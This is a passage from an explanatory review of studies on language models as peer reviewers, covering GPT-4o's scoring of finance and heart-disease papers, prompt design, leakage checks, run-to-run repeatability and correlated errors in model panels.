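With these examples, the marks on different dimensions were more strongly correlated, with an average correlation of 0.525 (the paper's abstract misprints it as 5.25). Without examples, the correlations were generally lower, and the one between clarity and significance was 0.13. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the few-shot prompt separates the dimensions less well.

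The score sheets may explain this. The excellent one has higher marks than the mediocre one on all five dimensions, so the pattern in the prompt is that a text is either good or worse on every dimension. The spread of the marks (standard deviation in the table) also seems to follow the examples.

| Dimension | Marks in the two examples | Spread without examples | Spread with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
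| Novelty | 95 and 50 | 6.94 | 7.57 |
| Significance | 90 and 60 | 5.18 | 5.69 |
| Relevance | 95 and 73 | 5.61 | 5.38 |
| Clarity | 95 and 75 | 4.30 | 3.39 |
| Soundness | 85 and 78 | 6.24 | 4.35 |

The spread grew for the two dimensions on which the examples' scores differed most, and shrank most for soundness, on which their scores were nearly the same. Five dimensions are too few to be sure the two are linked. The zero-shot prompt also defines each dimension at some length, while the few-shot prompt has only brief descriptions. The missing definitions could explain some of the lost separation.

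This matters for the heart-disease study because a paper that is good overall and one that is bad overall would give GPT-4o the same pattern. The gaps between published and unpublished preprints were almost equal for originality, significance and interest to readers. None of these experiments tried a pair with mixed strengths, such as an original study with weak methods and a dull one with excellent methods, which might help a model score each dimension separately.

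The examples also didn't make the models' marks more alike. Without them, the average marks ranged from 80.7 for Grok 2 to 83.8 for Doubao-pro, and the differences between models were statistically significant. With them, the averages ranged more widely, from 79.7 for Gemini 2.0 to 85.2 for Hunyuan-large. GPT-4o's average rose from 80.9 to 82.0, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 82.6 to 80.1.

Total scores did move a little closer to the human ones, with the typical gap shrinking from 0.47 to 0.38 standard deviations. But this compares overall levels, and Zhu and colleagues don't report whether the models' rankings of the texts also moved closer to the human experts' rankings. In addition, only one expert marked each text.

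### Telling the model the score

A more direct way to influence a model is to put a score for the manuscript itself in the prompt. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, did this with 98 health papers that a university had assessed internally using REF criteria. Two to four specialists had reviewed each paper. They tested two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 10B, and one large one, Llama 3.1 405B.

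In their prompt, Preiss and Yang presented the score as the verdict of another program that had already screened the paper, and told the model to depart from it only on substantial evidence. They actually supplied every score from 1 to 4 in turn. In their main setting, which used Llama 3.1 8B, the model's final score matched the supplied one in 32% of cases. The match rate reached 48% in other settings. A model that ignored the supplied score would match it 25% of the time, because exactly one of the four supplied scores would equal its own.

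When the supplied score was correct (the rounded average of the specialists' scores), accuracy rose in all seven combinations of model and prompt. The smallest gain was in the main setting, from 49.0% to 55.1%. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 63.9% to 84.4%.

The modest gain in the main setting is the net result of many changes in both directions. Across three runs of the 98 papers, with the correct score in the prompt, 69 of 150 wrong answers became right, but 51 of 144 right answers became wrong. Some of the changes in each direction are probably random and would have occurred in any second run.

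Preiss and Yang also used another language model to check whether the models' reviews contained the specialists' reasons. When a model had originally scored a paper too low, its reviews covered 76–79% of the specialists' reasons for a high score. When it had scored a paper too high, its reviews covered only 20–24% of the specialists' reasons for a low score. Coverage of weaknesses in the methods was 10–16%. Supplying the correct score could lower a model's score without getting its reviews to identify the faults that had lowered the specialists' score.

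The gains in this experiment don't show what reference examples can achieve, because the prompt contained the specialists' score for the manuscript. A model can improve its accuracy just by moving towards that score, which isn't available in real use. A reference example gives the score of some other paper, so the model still has to work out whether the manuscript is better or worse. But if a model overlooks most of the specialists' criticisms even when the prompt contains their score, one bad paper on a different subject is unlikely to make it find them.

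### What a good and a bad paper can add

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed the example papers given to GPT-4o itself while keeping the scored manuscripts the same. The two closest tests did not use example papers. Zhu and colleagues used score sheets, and the 2024 trial on ICLR papers used one example review, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy by two points. The tests that did use example papers showed the models only titles and abstracts, so the effect of full-length examples like those in the heart-disease prompt is unknown.

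Judging by results from related models, giving GPT-4o one good and one bad paper as reference examples will probably change the ranking very little. Most of these results are consistent with the AUROC or the rank correlation rising or falling by a few hundredths. The examples may change how widely the scores spread, but they can't be relied on to make the scores less lenient.

Yang and colleagues could still find out what their two examples contributed by scoring the 1,083 preprints again without them before OpenAI shuts down the snapshot. This would cost about $32 for manuscripts of 12,000 tokens.

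Using two full-length papers as reference examples makes the prompt about three times as long, so for the same price GPT-4o could score each manuscript three times without them. Averaging those scores is the safer choice. A written description of each score level would add only a few hundred tokens to the prompt.

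## GPT-4o as referee for finance and accounting papers

The heart-disease study had two problems that better reference examples could not have fixed. Every preprint was online before GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, and the rubric did not score whether the methods were sound. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (October 2026), Lu, Luo and Yu addressed both problems by using the same snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, to score finance papers that journals published only after the cutoff, and by asking for a separate correctness score.

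They conclude that GPT-4o's marks for a finance paper's correctness and clarity are informative, but its marks for importance are not. The correctness mark helped predict publication in every version of their test. Their evidence that GPT-4o can't judge importance is much weaker.

### Conference papers and a three-sentence prompt

The papers come from the January 2024 meeting of the American Finance Association (AFA) and six finance meetings that the National Bureau of Economic Research held the same year. Conference programs are a good source because they keep the version from the meeting. An archive such as SSRN provides only the latest version, which may include changes that referees asked for. Lu, Luo and Yu excluded a poster session for doctoral students and four papers with missing data or possible leakage, which left 276 papers.

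GPT-4o received each paper in full, including tables, references and appendices. The median paper was about 32,600 tokens long, so one reading costs about eight cents at OpenAI's list price. The prompt has three sentences. It asks GPT-4o to act as a referee for a finance journal, write a report, recommend acceptance, revision or rejection, and give an overall score from 0 to 100 and four marks from 0 to 10:

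- Originality: whether the paper has a new idea, dataset, design or synthesis.
- Significance: how important the question is, and how large the contribution is if the results are correct.
- Correctness: whether the analysis, design, logic and interpretation are convincing.
- Exposition: how clear and well organised the paper is.

The prompt doesn't describe any score levels, include reference examples or explain how to weigh the four marks. Lu, Luo and Yu call it the naive prompt, since a referee who had never studied prompting might type something like it. Unlike the heart-disease prompt, it has GPT-4o write a review, which comes before the marks in the reply. Lu, Luo and Yu ran the prompt four times on each paper, in separate sessions, and averaged the results.

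A paper counted as a success if one of the three leading finance journals published it within two years of the meeting. Lu, Luo and Yu searched journal databases by title and author, then checked by hand and found nine published papers whose titles had changed. Only 18 of the 276 papers (6.5%) had appeared in a top-three journal. Another nine had appeared in other journals and counted as failures, as did papers still under review, although finance papers often take more than five years to get accepted.

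GPT-4o was very lenient by comparison. Its overall scores averaged 81.9 with a standard deviation of only 2.4, and about eight in ten papers scored between 79 and 85.

### What a 44% higher chance means

A paper scoring one standard deviation higher overall was 44% more likely to reach a top-three journal. This main result comes from a logistic regression, the method also used to calculate the publication chance in the hand-built confidence score.

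The regression measures the score in standard deviations, so one unit is 2.4 points. The score's coefficient was 0.495, so each extra unit multiplies the odds of publication by exp(0.495), or 1.64. A paper with a 6.5% chance of publication would have about a 10.2% chance if it scored one unit higher and 4.1% if one unit lower. Lu, Luo and Yu averaged how steeply each paper's chance rises with its score and got 2.9 percentage points per unit. Dividing 2.9 by the base rate of 6.5% gives the 44%.

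The regression includes controls because GPT-4o could read the authors' names. If GPT-4o gave famous authors high scores, and journals favoured the same people, the scores would predict publication even if it hadn't assessed the paper. Three of the controls measure reputation: whether any author worked at a top-twenty finance school, the best publication record among the authors, and whether any of them had recently been an editor at one of the journals. The others are the paper's length, the number of authors and which conference it came from. In this sample, the number of authors predicted publication, but none of the three reputation measures did.

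With only 18 published papers, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The standard error on the 2.9 points is 1.3, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 5.5 points, or a relative increase of about 5% to 85%. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten positive cases per variable in a logistic regression, but this one has seven variables and so fewer than three cases for each. Estimates from so few cases also tend to be too large.

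The effect is modest even if the estimate is exactly right. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for the heart-disease marks, a coefficient of 0.495 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64. If an editor sorted the 276 papers by overall score, the top half would contain about 12 of the 18 published papers, compared with an average of nine in a randomly chosen half.

### Which marks predicted publication

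Lu, Luo and Yu then replaced the overall score with each of the four marks in turn. They repeated this with a guide for referees in the prompt, with a newer model and with accounting papers. The table shows the coefficient per standard deviation, with its z-statistic in brackets. A z-statistic above 1.96 or below -1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

| Mark | GPT-4o, finance | GPT-4o with guide, finance | GPT-5, finance | GPT-4o, accounting |
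|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.50 (2.4) | 0.20 (0.8) | 0.81 (1.9) | 1.56 (2.2) |
| Correctness | 0.69 (2.0) | 0.76 (2.2) | 0.68 (2.3) | 1.51 (2.1) |
| Exposition | 0.67 (2.7) | 0.01 (0.0) | 0.49 (1.7) | 1.27 (1.9) |
| Originality | -0.07 (-0.3) | -0.19 (-0.8) | -0.15 (-0.7) | 0.90 (1.6) |
| Significance | -0.14 (-0.6) | -0.23 (-1.0) | 0.39 (1.3) | -0.24 (-0.4) |

In the main test, GPT-4o's marks for correctness and exposition predicted publication, but its marks for originality and significance did not. Correctness and exposition each fitted the outcomes better alone than the overall score did. Lu, Luo and Yu infer that the overall score is less informative because it includes marks that carry no information.

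The referee guide was a 2017 article by Berk, Harvey and Hirshleifer, placed in full before the naive prompt. They advise referees that most submitted papers are correct, so the decision often depends on a paper's importance. With the article in the prompt, GPT-4o's marks for originality and significance still predicted nothing. The coefficient for exposition fell from 0.67 to 0.01, although the papers, the model and the definition of exposition were the same. One of the two marks behind the main finding therefore depends heavily on what else is in the prompt.

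The accounting test used 41 papers from two conferences, in 2023 and 2024. Only five had reached a top-three accounting journal, and the regression has as many variables as before. Lu, Luo and Yu sensibly focus on the pattern in this table rather than the size of the coefficients, but even the pattern is doubtful. The coefficient for originality (0.90) is larger than the one for correctness in the main test. It is not statistically significant because the sample is tiny, so the result doesn't show that the originality mark is uninformative.

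GPT-5 gave every finance paper a lower correctness score than GPT-4o did, by 1.74 points on average, although the two models' overall scores averaged the same. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal to anyone who takes an 8 for correctness to mean that a paper is sound.

Lu, Luo and Yu conclude that GPT-5 is no better than GPT-4o at judging whether a paper matters. But GPT-5's coefficient for significance was 0.39, up from -0.14, and close to the 0.49 for exposition that they count as support for their finding. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning effort, so it did little of the step-by-step reasoning that most distinguishes newer models from GPT-4o. A fair test of whether a stronger model can judge importance would use more reasoning effort.

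Correctness is the only mark that predicted publication in all four columns. Three of the columns use the same 18 published papers, so they are not independent, but the result doesn't depend on one prompt or one model.

### The check for leakage

GPT-4o's training data can't include the published version of any paper in the test, which rules out the most obvious form of leakage. The earliest journal publication in the finance sample went online on 28 October 2023, four weeks after the model's knowledge cutoff.

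GPT-4o could still have picked up a hint, because economists often list papers on their websites with a note that a journal has invited a revision. A model that had read such a note might score the paper higher. To check for this, Lu, Luo and Yu gave GPT-4o a paper's title in a fresh session and asked for its publication status, journal and year, with the option of answering that it did not know. They then asked again with the authors' names included. Both times, they set the temperature to zero to bring out any memorised answer.

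The researchers asked GPT-4o about the publication status of every paper, including the unpublished ones, because a model that guesses "published" at random will sometimes be right. GPT-4o said it did not know for 96% of the papers when given only the title, and for 90% when given the title and authors. With the title and authors, it called 10.4% of the unpublished papers published, but only 7.4% of the published ones, so its claims look like guesses. It never said that a journal had asked for a revision.

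Of the 27 papers published in a journal within the two years, GPT-4o named the right journal for one from the title and for another from the title and authors. According to the submission dates printed in the published articles, both papers were submitted after the cutoff, so no decision could have been public by then. GPT-4o also named the journal of a paper submitted in May 2023, and Lu, Luo and Yu removed that paper from every regression.

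Finally, they added GPT-4o's answers about publication to the regression. If the score predicted publication only because GPT-4o had memorized outcomes, controlling for these answers should shrink the score's coefficient. The coefficient fell only slightly, from 0.495 to 0.491 with the title-only answers and to 0.466 with the others. Among the 248 papers that GPT-4o did not label as published, it was 0.438.

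This is a far stronger defence against leakage than the heart-disease study has, and other researchers could copy it easily. It can't rule out subtler familiarity, because many of these papers probably circulated as drafts before October 2023, and GPT-4o's training data may have included discussions of them that it can't link to a title. GPT-4o scored papers 0.41 standard deviations higher when it judged that they were published, but that judgement did not predict which papers journals accepted.

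GPT-5 needed more care because some of the papers were published before its cutoff, 30 September 2024. It named the right journal for four papers. Two of these were already submitted or online before that date, and Lu, Luo and Yu dropped both from all the finance regressions.

### Right but not important?

Lu, Luo and Yu have a plausible explanation for their finding. A reader can check from the paper alone whether the evidence supports a conclusion, but whether the question matters depends on a changing literature and on what people in the field value, little of which is in the paper. Lepori, Andersen and Donnay (2026) make a similar distinction for research on science generally in *Opinion paper*. They argue that language models are better at interpreting a text than at making judgements that depend on a particular setting, and more dependable on broad patterns than on individual papers.

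However, conference committees had already selected the papers in the test, partly because they address important questions. The selected papers therefore differ less in importance than in execution, and even an excellent judge of importance would have trouble predicting which ones journals accept. The advice from Berk and colleagues concerns everything that authors submit to journals, which is a much wider range of work. No such committee had screened the heart-disease preprints, and GPT-4o gave the published group clearly higher marks for originality and significance. Lu, Luo and Yu mention the selection as a limit on their evidence but don't consider that it could produce their main result.

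The two-year window may also favour correctness and exposition, because it rewards papers that were nearly finished when the authors presented them. A polished, complete paper needs fewer rounds of revision, while an unusual one may take years to convince referees. GPT-4o's correctness mark could therefore be measuring how finished a paper is. Nobody checked whether papers with high correctness marks contained fewer errors, and a publication record cannot establish that GPT-4o can judge correctness.

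The study also doesn't test whether the coefficients for the marks differ from each other. The coefficient for correctness was significant and the one for originality was not, but that doesn't make the difference between them significant. Their z-statistics imply standard errors of about 0.35 and 0.21. If the two estimates are independent, the difference of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.40, which leaves it just short of the usual threshold for significance. The difference between exposition and originality does reach that threshold, but exposition is the mark that stopped working when the guide was in the prompt.

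Human referees' scores for the same 276 papers would settle much of this. If their significance scores predicted publication and GPT-4o's did not, GPT-4o's scores would be failing to capture something that people can see. Lu, Luo and Yu could not make that comparison because finance journals keep referee reports confidential, so they ask journals to release anonymised reports.

They nevertheless recommend that journals let models do the technical check and people judge the contribution, though many journals forbid referees to upload manuscripts to a model. The proposal is reasonable if editors treat the model's criticisms as leads to follow up, but it would be risky to skip checking the methods because a paper got a high correctness mark.

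### Whether separate marks carry separate information

In the heart-disease study, it was unclear whether GPT-4o's five marks reflected five judgements or one overall impression. Correlations between the marks would have helped, and Lu, Luo and Yu publish them for the finance papers. Correctness had almost no correlation with originality (0.05) or significance (-0.08), but it correlated with exposition at 0.41, and originality correlated with significance at 0.29. GPT-4o was therefore making at least two distinct judgements, one about execution and one about contribution.

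The prompt, which defines each dimension in a sentence and includes no good or bad example, may have helped. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested separated the dimensions less well after seeing an excellent and a mediocre score sheet.

At least 40% of the variation in the four-run average marks for originality must be random, and at least 27% for correctness. The originality figure can be worked out from the marks, which are whole numbers with a mean of 8.31. Their variance in a single run must be at least 0.31 × 0.69, or 0.21, which is the variance if every mark is an 8 or a 9. The four-run averages have a variance of only about 0.10. Averaging four runs divides the random variance by four but doesn't change the variance due to real differences between papers, so the minimum random share can be calculated from the drop from 0.21 to 0.10.

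Random variation pulls a regression coefficient towards zero, so it may have hidden part of any link between originality and publication. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the estimate for originality was slightly negative. It also can't explain the low correlation between correctness and originality, which would still be below 0.1 after correcting for noise of this size.

A more detailed rubric might produce more consistent scores. The four definitions and the scales come from Newton and Riddiough's *AI Referees in Finance* (2026), which gave a model a fuller rubric for AFA papers. Lu, Luo and Yu say the resulting scores were highly repeatable, and they suggest testing next whether the fuller rubric also makes the originality and significance scores better at predicting publication.

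Adding more dimensions also has limits. Lepori and colleagues describe a study in which de Winter had ChatGPT-4 rate abstracts from the journal *PLOS ONE* on many criteria. De Winter then used principal component analysis, which combines ratings that rise and fall together into a single score. This produced three components: quality and reliability, accessibility and understandability, and novelty and engagement. A long rubric may therefore provide only about three distinct pieces of information.

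The components related to later attention in almost the opposite way to the finance marks, where correctness was useful and originality was not. Accessible abstracts had more readers on the reference manager Mendeley, and accessibility and novelty together were related to citations and social-media attention. Quality and reliability were hardly related to impact. ChatGPT-4 saw only abstracts, which leave out most of what is needed to judge reliability, and editors value different things in a paper from the researchers who cite it. How informative the same kind of mark looks can depend on which outcome a researcher compares it with.

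### Choosing between research proposals

A research proposal has no results to check, so judging one depends much more on whether the work is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this with proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

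The benchmark, which did not test GPT-4o, consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart, with strong confidence. A model has to pick the one that researcher preferred, and guessing gives 50%. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would manage 77%. Most of the other models were near chance, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was among the best on general tests of working as an agent. The margin of error is about 10 points for each model, so the models' ranking is unreliable.

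The results also show that people find these judgements hard. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with each other on 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. In the transcripts, 21% of the disagreements came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, and 23% from different expectations about how a technique would turn out. The 77% figure applies only to pairs chosen because one proposal seemed clearly better. If finance editors disagree about importance to a similar degree, no referee, human or machine, could predict their decisions well from a significance mark.

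The models often focused on how well a proposal answered its original question, which caused some of their errors. They did this even though they saw the same rubric as the researchers, which said not to. GPT-4o similarly gained nothing from reading that importance is what counts. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall accuracy was 60%, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question, far below chance. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

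Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Most models were least accurate when given neither a rubric nor examples of researchers' preferences. Adding examples to the rubric helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Anthropic's Opus 5. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked.

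Models do better on some other tests of research judgement. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) introduces TASTE-BENCH, in which models choose between candidate steps in long research and engineering tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.7% under a stricter rule, which counts an answer only if the model chooses correctly with the candidates in both orders. Guessing at random each time would score 25%. A model can evidently choose the next step in a project well and still predict poorly which project experts would rather start.

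## Agreement between repeated runs and between different models

Yang and colleagues report one set of marks from one model for each heart-disease preprint. A second run of GPT-4o, or a different model, might have produced different marks. Researchers have measured both kinds of variation, mostly on conference papers. Marks that agree across runs or models can still be wrong, so they also need comparing with human judgements.

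Here is an invented example in which two models each score four papers twice.

| Paper | Human reviewers | Model A, run 1 | Model A, run 2 | Model B, run 1 | Model B, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

Model A gives the same scores on every run, but their rank correlation with the human scores is 0. If a third model gave the same scores as model A, the two would agree perfectly and both would be useless. Model B's runs have a rank correlation of only 0.4 with each other, but each has a correlation of 0.8 with the human scores, and their average ranks the papers in the same order as the human scores.

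Poor repeatability limits accuracy. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in single scores that comes from stable differences between papers; the rest is random. If it is 0.25, a single score can't be expected to correlate with any other measure at more than 0.5, the square root of 0.25.

### How closely GPT-4o repeats itself

GPT-4o gives very consistent results on some simpler tasks. In *Classification performance and reproducibility of GPT-4 omni for information extraction*, it extracted facts from veterinary records. Agreement between runs, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect), was 0.98 at temperature 0 and 0.93 at temperature 1, compared with 0.8 between people. In *Remote Sensing-Oriented World Model* (2025), GPT-4o scored images from 0 to 10 in five separate runs and gave 88.2% of them the same score every time.

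Huang and Zhou ran GPT-4o-mini three times on the titles and abstracts of all 11,513 scored ICLR 2025 submissions. The three scores for a paper had an average standard deviation of only 0.23 points on a ten-point scale, but the intraclass correlation was 0.417, so more than half of the variation in single scores was random. Both results are possible because the model gives most papers nearly the same score. In their smaller sample, 97% of its scores fell between 6 and 8. When scores are that close together, small random changes can reorder the papers.

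Human reviewers of ICLR 2025 papers were even less consistent than the model, though only slightly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.327. But a single human reviewer's scores predicted the average of the paper's other reviewers much better (rank correlation 0.445) than GPT-4o-mini's scores predicted the human average (0.204).

The finance study by Lu, Luo and Yu used the same GPT-4o snapshot as the heart-disease study and allows a rough estimate for that model. The random share of its four-run averages was at least 40% for originality and 27% for correctness, which implies at least 73% and 60% for a single run. Conference committees had already selected those papers, which probably made them more alike than preprints are, so the random share of the heart-disease marks may be smaller.

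Random variation between runs could still matter. If it accounts for half of the variation within the published and unpublished groups, averaging five runs would raise the AUROC from 0.69 to about 0.74, under the bell-curve assumption used earlier.

### Ten identical scores in a row

Scores from newer models also vary from run to run. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, describes a University of Auckland study in which language models reviewed 200 ICLR papers ten times each. GPT-6-Sol gave 56.5% of the papers the same score in all ten runs. The figure was in the low thirties, in percent, for GPT-6-Luna, which OpenAI recommends as a replacement for the November GPT-4o snapshot.

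Ten identical scores in a row is a hard test, although Voss thinks a model that fails it does not meet the most basic requirement for a reviewer. A model that gives each paper its usual score 90% of the time would pass for only 35% of papers (0.9^10). For 91.5% to 100% of the papers, all ten scores stayed within one point. That is good enough for rough sorting, but one point can decide the outcome for a paper near the threshold.

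Repeating a yes-or-no style judgement may help less than repeating a score. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5-mini rated possible sources of bias in health studies five times each, a task closer to systematic review than to peer review. The five ratings were identical in 62% of 1,019 cases, and in only 32% for the type of bias with the least agreement. Taking the most common rating barely changed performance. Averaging scores can reveal small differences between papers, but a majority vote usually gives the answer that a single run was most likely to give.

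### Whether a longer prompt makes the scores steadier

AIPR is a commercial service that reviews manuscripts with a much more elaborate prompt than the heart-disease study used. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) tested it against public decisions from ICLR 2026. Georgantas founded the company and stands to gain from a good result, but published the hypotheses in advance and released the scores and analysis code.

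AIPR gives the model a rubric of about 2,200 words. The model reads the PDF and scores novelty, rigour, applicability, clarity and citations from 0 to 100, giving reasons and quoting the manuscript. In a second pass, it checks the quotations and searches for missing references. A fixed formula then combines the five scores, giving the most weight to novelty and applicability.

AIPR used GPT-5.4-mini to score 300 ICLR submissions, of which 150 were rejected, 100 were accepted for posters and 50 for talks. The AUROC was 0.82. ICLR released its decisions five months after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model can't have learned them in training. Removing the 70 papers that were on a preprint server before the cutoff left the AUROC at 0.83. However, the sample deliberately includes many papers chosen for talks, which are probably easier to tell apart from rejected ones.

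The score worked best for identifying weak papers. ICLR had rejected 90% of the papers in the lowest-scoring fifth, compared with half of the whole sample. Among accepted papers, the rank correlation between AIPR's score and the reviewers' average rating was only 0.11.

Georgantas then gave 100 of the papers to the larger GPT-5.4, once with the full pipeline and once with a one-paragraph prompt. With the short prompt, the model had to rate how good the paper was from 0 to 100 and give a reason in one or two sentences.

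| GPT-5.4 | Full pipeline | One paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Median standard deviation between runs | 0.7 points | 2.8 points |

The difference in AUROC could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The test could reliably detect only a gap of 0.10 or more, so the pipeline may still be somewhat better. Georgantas concludes that current models are already intelligent enough for this task but lack reliability. That conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to GPT-4o, which did far worse than o4-mini with the same basic prompt in Yamada and colleagues' ablation study.

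The evidence on repeatability comes from ten papers with two repeat runs each. The pipeline's advantage is statistically significant (p = 0.014), but two runs give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation.

The pipeline also bunches its scores together, which is a bigger problem. With a cutoff of 60, it accepted almost every paper and had a balanced accuracy of 51%, compared with 72% for the one-paragraph prompt. Bunching reduces the standard deviation without making the ranking more stable. Moving every score from the one-paragraph prompt three-quarters of the way towards 70 would also have reduced its standard deviation from 2.8 to 0.7, and the papers would have stayed in the same order. Georgantas defends the bunching because a stable number is easier for a reviewer to act on. But for ranking papers, random variation matters only relative to the differences between papers, so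 intraclass correlations would be a fairer comparison.

Combining several marks into one score also reduces random variation. If the errors in AIPR's five marks are independent and equally large, the overall score from its formula has about half the standard deviation of a single mark. Similarly, averaging sixteen runs of the short prompt could reduce the standard deviation of its score from 2.8 to 0.7 without bunching the scores.

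### Different models on the same papers

Switching models can change the scores much more than rerunning the same model. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compares six AI reviewers on the same 150 papers. Two reviews of a paper by the same reviewer differed by 0.12 to 0.81 points on average, depending on the reviewer. But the reviewers had very different standards. Three rated at least 96% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its submissions.

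An editor can correct for differences in leniency between models by changing the threshold, but it is harder to correct for models that misjudge the same papers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compares human reviews of 300 ICLR 2026 submissions with reviews by models from three companies. The models' scoring patterns differed, but all of them used a narrower range of scores than the human reviewers, and none reproduced the gap in human ratings between papers accepted as posters and those accepted as talks.

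How well models agree also depends on the task. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three models checked whether a review had found a known error, and their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. When a similar set of three models judged whether a criticism of a paper was valid, the correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58. Judging a paper's quality is more like the second task, since there is no known answer to check against.

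### Eight models and fewer than three extra opinions

If models make different mistakes, a panel of them should be more accurate than any one model. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models from different families and 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. The test covered the whole review process, from independent reviews through author replies and discussion to the area chair's decision.

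A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as another person's did. Kimi K3 did best. This result is better than GPT-4o-mini's on ICLR 2025, though the newer models' training data may include the public reviews of some of these papers.

Adding models helped much less than adding people would have. The panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Together, the eight reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses people had raised. If the models had missed weaknesses independently, each would have had to miss about 87–91% of them for the panel to miss that many. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), the main measure doesn't count valid concerns that only the models raised, so it doesn't show that their reviews were worse overall.

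The likely reason is that the models shared their errors. Wei and colleagues found that the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

### The effective number of reviewers

Suppose each reviewer's score is the paper's true quality plus an error. All the errors have the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two reviewers correlate at *r*. The average of *n* scores then has an error variance of

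σ²(1 + (*n* - 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent reviewers has an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* - 1)*r*)

With eight reviewers and a correlation of 0.3, this is 8/3.1, or about 2.6. The table shows how quickly the benefit of adding reviewers shrinks.

| Reviewers on the panel | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
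|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The correlation here is between errors, not scores. Two excellent reviewers would give highly correlated scores, which is harmless because both scores reflect the paper's quality.

Human reviewers share some errors too, so 2.4 to 3.0 people are equivalent to slightly fewer independent reviewers. If people's errors correlate at 0.1 and models' at 0.3, and each model is as accurate as each person, then eight models are equivalent to 3.1 people under the formula, which is close to what Wei and colleagues found.

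*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used the same formula on a simpler task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine models included GPT-4o, and 100 people had labelled each of the 1,000 items. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with similarly correlated errors could not raise that above 2.6.

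The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Human panels were not fully independent either, but they were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across this and two similar datasets.

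*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people by one measure and 4.2 to 6.5 by another, so most of the models added very little by either measure.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Errors were more similar between models that shared a developer or a design, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. Models are trained on much of the same text, so they probably develop many of the same tendencies. If a confident abstract raises GPT-4o's score, it may well raise the scores from the other models on the panel.

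### Attempts to make the models more independent

Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including choosing more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging the models from conforming. None restored independent judgement while also improving the panel's scores.

Newsroom America's article reports that when the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. In a related experiment, nine models acted as area chairs. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. The comparison favored the human reviews, because the real area chairs had based their decisions on them.

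Better ways of combining the votes make little difference. Kohli tried giving more weight to the more accurate models and using a standard method that estimates each voter's error rates. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with access to the correct answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training didn't remove the shared errors.

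Choosing the panel's members carefully is more promising. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. This raised the panels' effective size by 25–56%, by the more generous of their measures, and slightly improved their accuracy. They did not test this on research papers, and an editor would first need human judgements to find out which models complement each other.

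### What repeated runs can and cannot remove

The formula also applies to repeated runs of one model, where averaging removes random error but not a consistent bias. If the bias makes up 60% of the error variance, the errors of any two runs correlate at 0.6, as in the last column of the table. Eight runs are then equivalent to 1.5 independent reviewers, and the 30 runs Thelwall used are equivalent to 1.6.

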